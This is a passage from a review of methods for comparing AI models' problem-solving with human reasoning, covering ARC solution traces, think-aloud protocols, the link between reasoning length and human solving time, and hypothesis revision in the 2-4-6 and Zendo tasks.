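The averages barely differ because each person closely resembles half the group and is very different from the other half. With only P and Q in the study, the human–human average of 6 would be worse than random. When people fall into distinct subgroups like this, the distance to the closest match separates random order from both models much better than the average does. That distance also falls as the group grows, so the model and the held-out person should be compared with the same number of people.

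One puzzle is still weak evidence, because two of the 15 random orders match at least one person at a cost of 2. A random order would therefore look as humanlike as A or B about 13% of the time.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) include a random baseline in *Scheduling Thoughts*. They trained a language model to choose the order in which it fills the blanks of a Sudoku, then compared that order with one based on expert solving. Their score is a version of Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. It excludes pairs of moves that could be made in either order. Random order scored −0.002 and the learned order scored 0.735.

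The model learned this order from its own confidence in the correct digits, so it wasn't copying experts. But some of the agreement probably comes from Sudoku itself, since certain cells can't be worked out until others are filled. The expert order also appears to have been designed rather than recorded from people solving puzzles, so the score is little evidence of how much real solvers vary. Xu and colleagues add that the expert order may not suit an imperfect model, whose predictions can be more reliable in a different order.

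ARC has a similar problem with objects. People tend to finish one shape before starting the next, and a network may do so simply because neighbouring cells affect each other. Shuffling whole objects instead of single cells would make a harder baseline and a better test of whether the model works in the same order as people.

### Small changes and failed attempts

Most steps change only a small part of a grid. In TraceViT's data, the median step changes 7.8% of the cells. A model that did nothing at all would therefore agree with the next milestone on about 92% of them, which sounds impressive for a percentage score. Liu and colleagues compensate by giving extra weight to the cells that a step changes:

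```
weight of a cell = 1 + α    if the milestone changes it
weight of a cell = 1        otherwise
```

They set α to 3, so a changed cell counts four times as much as an unchanged one. For the median step, this raises the changed cells' share of the total weight from 7.8% to about 25%. Unchanged cells still make up the other three quarters, so an evaluation may need a larger α. In a raw count of mismatched cells, filling a 200-cell background outweighs placing the single marker cell that shows the solver has understood the rule. Dividing each step's cost by the number of cells it changed would give the two steps similar weight.

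Alignment as defined here also requires the model and the person to finish on the same grid. Scoring only solved puzzles is an easy way to guarantee this, but it would bias the result. Solved puzzles tend to be easier, so people's approaches to them probably vary less, and a shared final grid already makes the traces converge. For TRM, this restriction would also exclude more than half of the puzzles.

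When the model fails a puzzle, a researcher can let the path end on any human state and report the distance between the final grids separately. If enough people submitted the same wrong grid as the model, it is better to compare the model with those people. Similar intermediate states would then strengthen the evidence that they made the same mistake.

### Strategy without a trace

When a puzzle has several correct answers, the one a solver chooses gives some evidence of their strategy, even if nobody recorded the steps. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) used this idea to compare people with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The main test had 100 puzzles, each with three to eight correct answers. The puzzles included finding shortest paths through mazes, making 24 from four numbers, and placing one digit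 in any legal cell of a small Sudoku. The analysis covered 104 people, who each attempted every puzzle once, and 100 responses per puzzle from each model.

They kept only the correct answers and measured how the choices were distributed. If p(j) and q(j) are the shares of two groups that chose answer j, the *total variation distance* is:

```
TV(p, q) = 1/2 × sum over all answers j of |p(j) - q(j)|
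```

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for groups that never choose the same answer. If people split evenly between two answers and a model always gives the first, it is 0.5. The table also shows *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the choices are evenly spread.

| Solver | Distance from people | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.82 |
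| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The models were closer to each other (0.32 to 0.38) than to people. Asking them to answer like a human participant did not consistently close the gap.

The study doesn't report a human–human baseline, meaning how much two groups of people differ. Chance can explain only part of the gap, though. If five answers were equally popular, two samples of 100 from the same population would differ by about 0.11 on average.

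Some of the chosen answers suggest how the solvers worked. When making 24, people preferred expressions that avoided division and kept the numbers close to their displayed order, as if they were trying them out from left to right. Gemini tended to choose expressions that reordered the numbers. All the solvers favoured solutions that combine the numbers in two pairs. These features predicted people's choices well on new arithmetic puzzles, but similar features predicted choices little better than chance for Sudoku and two of the other puzzle types.

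Wang, Insulla and Montanari learned more by flipping Sudoku and Minesweeper boards top to bottom, which moves every answer without changing which ones are correct. After they mapped the answers back to the original cells, people's choices had shifted by 0.21, Gemini's by 0.75, Claude's by 0.86 and GPT's by 1.00. GPT chose almost entirely different cells on the flipped board. That would happen if it scanned the board from one edge and gave the first valid cell it found, although the study didn't test this rule.

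People's greater variety could mean that each person chooses fairly freely, or that each of the 104 people has a fixed habit and the habits differ. A separate test with pairs of puzzles offers some evidence for habits, because a person's answer to one puzzle helped predict their answer to the next even when the puzzles were unrelated. This link was much weaker in the models. A model sampled 100 times may be more like one person answering 100 times than like a crowd, so comparing it with a crowd would tend to make it look rigid.

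The study also shows that pooling different kinds of puzzle can mislead. Within each type, the models generally wrote more reasoning text for puzzles that took people longer, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, because arithmetic puzzles took people the most time but every model the least reasoning text. Averaging alignment costs over many kinds of ARC puzzle could hide a similar reversal, so it is safer to calculate them for each type first.

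Preferences among answers can show that two solvers work differently. But many procedures could produce the same preferences, so identifying the steps each solver took requires a trace of its intermediate states.

### A comparison still to be made

No published study appears to have aligned a recurrent solver's decoded grids with human logs of the same puzzles. LeGris and colleagues called for closer analysis of people's action traces and state-space trajectories when they released H-ARC in 2024. Liu and colleagues identify learning from human demonstrations as an open direction for TraceViT. This would involve training on the same kind of data.

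There is some reason to expect a negative result. In *Slots, Transitions, Loops*, Gao, Schölkopf and Geiger (2026) looked for meaningful stages in their own looped ARC solver, such as finding an object, moving it and then recolouring it, but found no consistent pattern across puzzles. They partly expected this, because training rewards only the final grid, not how the model reaches it. However, they didn't compare the solver's steps with human logs, and a model could follow people's order on some kinds of puzzle without having stages that mean the same thing in every puzzle.

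Researchers could already run a first study with public data, and H-ARC's evaluation puzzles are the best starting point. CogARC has far more people per puzzle, but all 75 of its puzzles come from ARC's training set. TraceViT and LoopViT train on up to a thousand generated examples of each training puzzle, so researchers would have to retrain them without those 75 puzzles before using CogARC.

To get the model's trace, the researchers would run each puzzle once in its original orientation, decode a grid after every pass and merge consecutive identical grids. If a puzzle's first decoded grid is already the final one, which may be common with TRM, the puzzle provides no information about order, so the study should report how many puzzles remain after excluding these.

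Researchers need a common starting point for the human logs. People in CogARC almost always begin by copying the input, so the input is a suitable starting point for alignment. H-ARC's editor opens with a small black square, so researchers would have to start each trace at the first grid with the right size and add a penalty for any difference between that grid and the input. Before seeing any model results, they would also need to decide how to handle erased attempts and steps forced by the editor.

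Each puzzle would then yield three sets of distances: between the model and each person, between each person and the others, and between the model's edits, shuffled at the object level, and each person. The shuffled version should keep the model's pace so that only the order differs. The clearest result to report would be where the model ranks among the people. A model would resemble people in its order of work if it ranked near the middle and was clearly closer to them than its shuffled version was, on failed puzzles as well as solved ones.

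Comparing LoopViT and TraceViT would be particularly useful. TraceViT builds on LoopViT's design but trains on milestones, and Liu and colleagues also trained a version with all of TraceViT's other additions but no milestones. Scoring that version and the full model against the same human logs would show whether machine-written milestones bring a solver closer to the way people draw, or only closer to the kind of solution the milestones describe.

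## Comparing a model's reasoning text with people thinking aloud

Drawing logs record nothing while a person pauses to think, and people do much of the work on ARC puzzles during those pauses. The *think-aloud method* captures some of this thinking. People say whatever comes to mind as they solve a problem, and researchers transcribe the recording and break it into steps. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can break that text into steps too and compare the two sets of steps.

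### When speech is good evidence

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out conditions for trusting what people say when they think aloud. People should talk during the task, because afterwards they have to reconstruct their thinking from memory. The experimenter should ask them only to keep talking, never to explain themselves, because someone who has to justify each move may look for reasons and then solve the problem differently. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a researcher prompted chemistry students to keep talking after five seconds of silence.

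A recording of one ARC puzzle shows why the timing matters. In *An N=1 observational study on interpretability of Natural General Intelligence (NGI)*, a blogger transcribes their own speech while solving a puzzle from September 2025. Each grid contains shapes and a small multicoloured box that serves as a key. One row of the box lists the colours of the shapes, and the other lists the colours to fill them with. About two minutes in, the blogger guesses that the outside row always lists the shapes' colours. But in the test grid, the outside row is at the bottom. The blogger hesitates, chooses the top row, submits a wrong answer, then swaps the colours and gets the puzzle right.

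In a later analysis, the blogger described two equally simple rules and attributed the choice between them to luck. The recording shows that the blogger had leaned towards the correct rule more than a minute before choosing the other one, a detail missing from the later analysis.

Speech is an incomplete record of thinking too. The blogger spotted the matching shapes at a glance and says this wasn't a conscious process, so the recording contains the result but no steps leading to it. People also tend not to mention steps they have practised many times.

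Talking might also change how people solve a problem. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, using the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and gave 60 others no such instruction. On the same problems, those asked to think aloud solved 49% and the others 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to an average of two minutes.

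Both groups found the same problems hard. Success rates per problem correlated at 0.79 between the groups, compared with 0.83 between random halves of the think-aloud group. So talking seems to slow people slightly without changing what they find difficult. The correlation is weaker evidence that talking doesn't change their strategies, because people using different strategies could struggle with the same problems.

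### From a recording to a sequence of steps

To code a transcript, a researcher splits it wherever the speaker starts doing something different and gives each piece a label from a fixed list. Five labels are enough for a simple rule puzzle:

- *Propose*: state a rule or a new version of one.
- *Test*: compare a rule with an example.
- *Reject*: drop a rule.
- *Backtrack*: return to an earlier rule.
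- *Check*: verify an answer.

The table applies them to the blogger's recording and to an invented model text on the same puzzle.

| Step | Person | Model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose: the box is a key | Propose: the box is a key |
| 2 | Test: this explains the first example | Propose: the outside row lists the shapes' colours |
| 3 | Propose: the outside row lists the shapes' colours | Propose: the inside row lists them |
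| 4 | Test: this fits the other examples | Test: the inside row fails on the first example |
| 5 | Propose: the top row lists them | Test: it fails on the second example too |
| 6 | Check: submit a grid, which is wrong | Reject: the inside row |
| 7 | Reject: the top row | Backtrack: the outside row |
| 8 | Backtrack: the outside row | Check: the colours in the answer |
| 9 | Check: submit a grid, which is right | Check: the size of the answer |

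Both solvers make three proposals, two tests, two checks, one rejection and one backtrack. A study that only counted labels would find them identical. But the person tests an idea before moving to the next, while the model lists its candidates first and then eliminates one. A *transition matrix* captures this difference. For every pair of labels *a* and *b*, it gives the share of steps after *a* that are *b*:

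```
P(a → b) = (times b directly follows a) / (times any step directly follows a)
```

After a proposal, the person tests twice and checks once, while the model makes another proposal twice and tests once. The two sequences share only three of their eight transitions. The total variation distance, which the previous section used for choices of answer, is 0 for the labels and 0.63 for the transitions.

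Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, built transition matrices from 3,376 reasoning texts that two models wrote for programming tasks. They first merged neighbouring steps with the same label so that long elaborations wouldn't dominate. In the invented text, merging would turn the three opening proposals into one and hide the model's tendency to list candidates, so the matrix is worth calculating both with and without merging.

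They also used entropy to measure how varied the next step is. In the merged sequences, the entropy after a proposal is 0.92 bits for the person, who sometimes tests and sometimes checks, and zero for the model, which always tests. One short trace isn't enough to establish a habit, so a real comparison would need many attempts and the human–human and random-order baselines from the previous section.

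Two solvers can make identical transitions, such as proposing, testing, rejecting and proposing again, while considering completely different rules. To detect this, researchers can record the rule at each proposal and compare the rules on new inputs, as they would with final rules.

They also have to settle ambiguous cases. At step 8 the blogger says only that it may be "the other way around". Labelling this as backtracking assumes the blogger was returning to the outside-row rule. If the blogger swapped the colours because the first answer was wrong, the step is a new proposal. A written guideline and a second coder would at least show how often such choices affect the result.

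### Coding thousands of recordings

A sequence of labels shows that a solver backtracked but not where they returned to. Wurgaft and colleagues kept that information by turning each attempt at the Game of 24 into a *search graph*. Each node is the set of numbers still available, and each arrow is an operation.

Suppose a player starts with 1, 2, 3 and 4, multiplies 1 by 2, adds 3 and multiplies by 4. The graph runs from {1, 2, 3, 4} through {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5} to {20}, a dead end. If the player goes back and multiplies 2 by 3, a new branch leads from {2, 3, 4} to {4, 6} and then to {24}. If the player says they need a 6 to go with the 4, that is a *subgoal*, and the graph gets a backward arrow from {24} to {4, 6}.

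Coding think-aloud recordings by hand is slow, which is one reason older studies often had few participants. Wurgaft and colleagues used software to transcribe the recordings and a language model to write code that built each graph. A program checked the graphs for errors such as wrong arithmetic, and the model had up to five chances to correct them. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and at their pace all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took less than two hours and cost $74.

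Coding with language models was faster but somewhat less reliable. On 50 attempts that both researchers coded, each of the seven models agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other. Recordings of 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts also contained nothing relevant to the task, so the data probably over-represent people who find it easy to talk while they work.

The graphs show that people repeated the same short sequences of operations far more often than a simulated player making random legal moves. They solved 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem never tried dividing. A list of wrong answers would not have shown that they hadn't considered division.

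Conclusions about how subgoals relate to success also depended on which model coded the speech. In Claude's graphs, people solved 65% of problems when they set one subgoal and 53% when they set none. When DeepSeek V3 or Llama 4 Maverick coded the same speech, the relationships between subgoals and success were weaker or not significant. Those two models made more errors, so Claude's graphs may well be better.

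The coding scheme also limits what researchers can find. Wurgaft and colleagues mention the remark "There has to be some multiplication here", which their graphs cannot represent because it names neither an operation on particular numbers nor a subgoal. The same text could also look quite different under different schemes. Yin and colleagues used eight labels suited to programming, while *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) takes its labels from a scheme educators use to classify learning goals.

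Differences in style may also mislead a coder who compares people with models. Speech contains half-finished sentences, while a model's text often includes an explicit statement of the next step. "Let me verify this" is easy to label as a check, but a person who mutters "two, four, yes" may also be checking. Yin and colleagues found good agreement between human and automated labels (a kappa of 0.816), but all their texts came from models, so this is little evidence of how well the labels would agree on speech.

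Researchers could test for this bias by writing two versions of each transcript with the same known steps, one that sounds like speech and one that reads like model text. If the coder labels the two versions differently, it is responding to style. Researchers should also have people label a sample from each group and report the agreement for each group separately.

### The same problems, spoken and written

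Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They wrote 30 everyday problems that need no expertise and collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. Fifteen open models each solved every problem once, producing 450 texts. GPT-4.1 then marked where each of 28 "cognitive elements" appeared, such as breaking a problem into parts, verifying a step or assessing one's own knowledge. It scored each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

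In one problem, a friend is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. A person and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The person spoke 285 words and described their own feelings, including a fear that they knew "might not be true". The model wrote 744 words and discussed the situation as something "the user described". The problem's wording may explain part of this contrast, because it begins by telling the solver that *you* feel disconnected. A person can easily imagine feeling that way, while a model may treat the、statement as a user's request for advice.

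Every element in the human recordings also appeared in the model texts. After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models. Two were more common in people, awareness of the context (by 21.6%) and awareness of one's own abilities (by 7.5%).

Dividing scores by the logarithm of the text's length is a fairly mild adjustment. Olmo's text is 2.6 times as long as the person's, but the divisor for its scores would be only about 15% larger. The models' reasoning may therefore seem richer partly because they write more. It may also seem richer partly because people leave practised steps unsaid. Li and colleagues also compared how each trace divides its steps among the elements, which reduces the effect of length but not the effect of unsaid steps.

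Comparing correct and incorrect attempts within each group is easier to interpret, because it doesn't require speech and writing to be equivalent. People scored 1.81 for logical coherence in correct attempts and 1.02 in incorrect ones, a gap of 0.79, compared with 0.18 for models. In incorrect attempts, people often became confused and sometimes said that they were bad at this kind of problem. Models still wrote coherently, but their verification of individual steps fell by 71%.

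Li and colleagues also looked at the order of the elements. Across their larger set of problems, models most often began by building a solution, while the pattern most associated with success began by picking out the relevant details. On the 30 shared problems, the successful patterns of people and models had five of their seven elements in common. Li and colleagues suggest that the elements most predictive of success may reflect what the problems demand of any solver, so this overlap may not mean that people and models used similar strategies. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger current models may behave differently.

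Asking a model to sound more human doesn't necessarily make its text easier to compare with people's. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, gave GPT-4.1 a student's last remark during a chemistry problem and asked it to continue as a novice would. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model laid out a complete solution. Across 630 remarks by ten students, the model's text was wordier than theirs and followed more closely from what came before. Giving the model more information about the problem made its text even more coherent. Text from a model imitating a student is therefore a poor substitute for recordings of students, and it isn't evidence of how the model solves problems for itself.

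### Reasoning length and human time

A simpler comparison measures how much effort each problem takes, without examining the steps. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the time people needed with the number of tokens in a model's reasoning. According to Hu and Wang's (2026) summary of the results in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 across the seven kinds tested. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models and ARC the most, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

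The correlation of 0.97 rests on only seven averages, so a different choice of problems could change it a lot. The previous section's puzzles with several solutions gave a negative correlation when pooled, so correlations within one kind of problem are safer evidence.

Even these correlations can have uninteresting causes, such as longer questions taking both people and models longer. Arthur (2026) controlled for question length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Each of 120 people saw 40 of 160 pairs of events and chose which of two explanations better connected them. The number of reasoning tokens still correlated with the time people took, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models. For DeepSeek V3, which has no special training for reasoning, the correlation was 0.20, not significantly lower than DeepSeek-R1's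 0.33.

People and models also tended to fail on the same questions. People were right 82.5% of the time when R1 was right and 47.8% of the time when it was wrong. Each question had two options, so 47.8% is slightly below chance. The questions may have misled both in the same way, but a few errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so someone should check those questions by hand.

*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports a test with invented words in which o4-mini produced more reasoning on items that took people longer. However, the results as a whole didn't support a general correspondence between the length of a model's reasoning and the time people take.

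Researchers disagree more deeply about what such a correlation means when it does appear. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer or shorter on six of the original tasks, and its accuracy hardly changed on five. They suggest that models learn from data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations, and may simply reproduce that pattern.

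Hu and Wang reply with a more detailed test that compares easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as those without and with carrying. The two GPT-OSS models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people when problems were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model's reasoning length followed the same pattern. A general tendency to write more for hard-looking problems wouldn't easily produce this pattern.

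The reply makes crude verbosity a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that models and people use the same steps, because carrying adds work to almost any method that handles one digit at a time. To separate steps from difficulty, researchers could choose puzzles that people solve in different ways but in the same amount of time, then check whether the models' labelled steps differ in the same way. Length couldn't explain a match, because the human times are the same.

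### Resemblance that models learn from people

Language models are trained on many human explanations. A model may write "wait, let me check" because people write it, and any coder will then label it a humanlike check. Hu and Wang cite some evidence on the limits of imitation from an experiment with *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's reasoning text. The distilled models still wrote long reasoning, but the average correlation between its length and the time people took was 0.34, down from 0.64 in the original models. The distilled models evidently copied the form of the reasoning but not all of the pattern of effort. The original models had also learned from human writing, though, so this doesn't rule out human text as the source of their pattern.

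A stronger test would use newly designed puzzles with no published explanations and look at the ideas that solvers abandon. Written solutions usually leave out abandoned ideas, so a model has fewer examples to copy. If a model repeatedly considers the same wrong rules as people, in a similar order, a borrowed writing style is a poor explanation for the resemblance. Researchers could also test the same model before and after its reasoning training to see when the resemblance appears.

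A strategy learned from people is still a strategy, just as a child who learns long division from a teacher really does divide that way. But the training data undermine the claim that people and models arrived at the same method independently. Comparing texts also can't show whether the model uses the method it describes.

### When the full reasoning text is hidden

Most of the studies in this section use open models because their full reasoning is available. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) notes that providers of closed models typically hide the original reasoning and provide only the final answer, a summary or coarse controls. Researchers may still get a token count, as with o4-mini in the test with invented words, so they can compare the length of the reasoning with the time people take, but they can't label the hidden steps.

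Labelling a summary instead would bias the comparison. A researcher could accurately summarise the blogger's recording as "the box is a key, and its outside row lists the shapes' colours", but this omits the top-row rule, the wrong submission and the return to the earlier idea. If a researcher compared similar summaries of models' reasoning with full human recordings, models would appear to make fewer mistakes and backtrack less than people, even if they did both just as often.

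A model's summary is closer to an explanation a person gives afterwards than to thinking aloud, so it is fairer to compare it with that kind of explanation. People could solve the puzzle, then describe how they did it at about the same length as the model's summary. Researchers could also use the same software to summarise the think-aloud recordings and see which steps disappear. Both methods would make the comparison more even, but neither would recover the rules that the model tried and the summary left out.

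## Comparing how hypotheses change when new evidence arrives

An ordinary ARC puzzle shows all its demonstration pairs from the start, so a researcher often can't tell which pair prompted a solver to drop a rule, even with a full record of the solver's reasoning. When a task reveals its evidence piece by piece, the researcher knows what the solver had seen at every moment and can work out which rules each new observation contradicts. The solver should change only those rules.

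### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known task of this kind in 1960. The experimenter told participants that 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. Participants tried to find the rule by proposing other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one followed it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

To compare people with models, a researcher records the same things for both on every turn: the solver's current rule, the next test, the feedback and the rule afterwards. The invented sequence below also includes the answer that the solver's own rule predicts.

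| Turn | Current rule | Test | Predicted | Feedback | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even numbers going up by two | 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| 2 | Even numbers going up by two | 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| 3 | Even numbers going up by two | 1, 3, 5 | No | Yes | Numbers going up by two |
| 4 | Numbers going up by two | 101, 103, 105 | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
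| 5 | Numbers going up by two | 1, 2, 10 | No | Yes | Increasing numbers |
| 6 | Increasing numbers | 6, 4, 2 | No | No | Unchanged |

On turns 1, 2 and 4, the solver tests only triples that fit its current rule, and the rule doesn't change. It makes progress on turns 3 and 5, when it tries a triple that the rule forbids. The feedback on turn 3 contradicts only the "even" part of the rule, so the solver is right to drop that part and keep "going up by two".

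Wason measured this behaviour as the ratio of incompatible tests, which break the solver's current rule, to compatible ones, which fit it. The sequence above has three of each, so its ratio is 1. Summarising Wason's results, *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of 29 people announced the correct rule on their first try and 21 found it eventually. The ratio was 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the rest, which means only about one in five of the latter group's tests were incompatible.

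Psychologists called the preference for compatible tests *confirmation bias*, but such tests aren't always a mistake. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out an analysis that Klayman and Ha published in 1987. Whether a test can refute a rule depends on how that rule relates to the hidden one:

| Current rule | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|
| Narrower than the hidden rule | Only triples that break the current rule |
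| Broader than the hidden rule | Only triples that fit the current rule |
| Overlaps the hidden rule partly or not at all | Either kind |

Suppose the hidden rule is "even numbers going up by two" and the solver believes it is "increasing numbers". The triple 1, 2, 10 fits the solver's rule but breaks the hidden one, so the answer "no" refutes the solver's rule. Tests that fit the solver's rule work poorly in Wason's task because the example 2, 4, 6 suggests a rule that is too narrow. Researchers should therefore judge each test against the rule the solver held at the time.

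### How language models search for rules

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to 11 language models, counting a model twice if it ran both with and without a reasoning mode. Each starting triple fitted four possible rules. For example, the triple 79, 43, 31 contains only primes, never increases, is all positive and contains at least one prime. The models stated a rule before every test, and a program checked whether the test fitted that rule. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns.

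Without any special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with a higher ratio of incompatible tests generally did better, but the ratio explains only part of their success. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though it tested its rules less critically, with its ratio falling from 0.50 to 0.14.

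Changing the instructions gives better evidence that the choice of tests matters. Under one set of instructions, models had to build a triple opposite to the previous one in some respect. Under another, they had to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Both ideas came from experiments with people. Among the models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Among the others, averages calculated from the published results started at 19%, rising to 25% with the first set and falling to 13% with the second. Models often reasoned for longer under the new instructions, which may account for some of the gain. But QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% with the first set while writing less per turn.

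Gemini's 73% and the 72% of Wason's participants who eventually succeeded measure different things. Wason used one hidden rule, and people announced an answer when they felt ready. The models had to guess on every turn, and a game counted as solved if any guess was right, even if the model then changed its answer. A fair comparison would give people the same 80 games and require a guess on every turn.

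Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the original task. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and the hidden rule is that all three are animals. Players usually start with a narrower hypothesis and have to widen it. Of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of the 100 games, and only 27% of its tests fitted its current hypothesis. For models without reasoning training, between 66% and 82% of tests fitted the current hypothesis, and none of these models solved more than 41% of the games.

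The study also tracked how the rules changed. In a successful game, a model might broaden its rule from mammals to vertebrates to animals. In failed games, rules more often shifted to categories that only partly overlapped the hidden one. Models also proposed spelling rules, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one in 92% of its failed games. This seems unlike what a person would do, but the study had no human players, and a person who didn't recognize an item such as "tarsius glis" might well turn to its spelling too.

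These models are no longer among the strongest, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores. The methods still apply. The most useful part is probably tracking whether each rule becomes wider, narrower or just different, because this describes a revision without depending on its wording.

### Modelling revision with probabilities

The table of turns treats a solver as holding one rule at a time, but people often have several in mind and trust some more than others. A *Bayesian model* represents this by giving each candidate rule a weight. The starting weights, called *priors*, usually favour simple rules. After each piece of feedback, the model multiplies every weight by the probability of that feedback if the rule were true, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

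```
new weight of a rule = old weight × P(feedback | rule) / total for all rules
```

Suppose a person starts with three candidate rules, weighted 60%, 30% and 10%. Assume that feedback matches the true rule 95% of the time, to allow for slips and misremembered feedback. The table shows how the weights change over three tests from the earlier sequence, all answered yes.

| Candidate rule | Prior | After 8, 10, 12 | After 1, 3, 5 | After 1, 2, 10 |
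|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers going up by two | 60% | 60% | 7% | 1% |
| Numbers going up by two | 30% | 30% | 70% | 13% |
| Increasing numbers | 10% | 10% | 23% | 85% |

The first test does not change the weights because all three rules predict a yes. For the second test, the products are 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 and 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Dividing each by their total, 0.41, gives the weights in the table.

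To fit the model to people, a researcher also needs the probability of each response. Suppose that after the second test, people are asked whether 1, 2, 10 follows the hidden rule. The model adds up the three rules' predictions according to their weights:

```
P(yes) = 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.23 × 0.95 = 0.26
```

Under the model, a yes answer has probability 0.26 and a no answer has probability 0.74. The researcher takes the logarithm of the probability of each person's actual answer and adds these up. The total is the *log-likelihood*, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. To fit the model, the researcher adjusts the priors and the error rate to bring the total closer to zero. Raising the error rate from 5% to 20%, for instance, changes the predicted share of yes answers from 26% to 31%. Almost any model will fit if it has enough adjustable numbers, so the researcher should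 check it on responses that weren't used for fitting.

The list of candidates is a more serious weakness. If a person is thinking of "all even or all odd", no weighting of these three rules will properly describe their hypothesis.

### Letting a language model suggest the rules

In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write the candidate rules in English. Their model keeps a small pool of these rules. After each new result, GPT-4 Turbo revises the rules that fit worst and leaves those that already fit unchanged. The model then reweighs the pool, favouring short rules that fit the evidence. The refinement loops described earlier work on a fixed set of examples, whereas this model revises its rules as results come in.

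One test used Zendo, a game about arrangements of coloured blocks. Players see one arrangement that follows a hidden rule, build seven of their own and learn whether each follows it, then judge eight new ones. In one run, the model's hypothesis was "There must be a blue block". It then learned that an arrangement with a blue block touching a green one did not follow the hidden rule, so it changed its hypothesis to require a blue block touching a red one. The model kept the requirement for a blue block and added a condition that explained why the arrangement failed.

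Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues compared several versions of the model with 30 people who each played ten games. A *hard* rule always holds, while a *fuzzy* rule allows exceptions. The R² column gives the share of variation in people's accuracy, across rules and types of arrangement, that each version explains.

| Solver | Average score out of 8 | R² | Log-likelihood of people's answers |
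|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | – | – |
| Hard rules, revised after each result | 6.55 | 0.10 | −5,210 |
| Fuzzy rules, revised after each result | 5.35 | 0.57 | −1,479 |
| Fuzzy rules, all results considered at once | 4.57 | 0.05 | −1,661 |
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 | 0.25 | – |

The most accurate version was the least like people because it was overconfident. The version closest to people allowed exceptions to its rules and revised them step by step. Removing either feature made the fit much worse.

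Even the best fit predicts people's answers only slightly better than a coin toss. People gave 2,400 answers, so guessing each with a coin toss would score about −1,664. The best fit's score of −1,479 is equivalent to giving each answer a probability of 54%. The researchers chose some settings, including different allowances for the two kinds of exception, because those settings made the model behave more like people, but they didn't fit it to the human answers automatically.

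The model also chose its own experiments, so it had different evidence from the people it was predicting. The comparison uses only judgements made at the end of the game, so it doesn't show which rules people held along the way. The comparison supports the idea that people revise a few uncertain rules step by step, but another process could lead to similar final answers.

Changing the order of evidence tests revision more directly. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a Bayesian model that keeps every candidate must end with the same weights regardless of the order of observations. People's conclusions, however, can depend on that order. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, modelled an experiment in which people saw numbers one by one and predicted which others belonged with them. After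 30, 31, 33, people settled on numbers around 30 and tended to keep that idea even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When the same seven numbers were shown with 31 second to last, people settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31.

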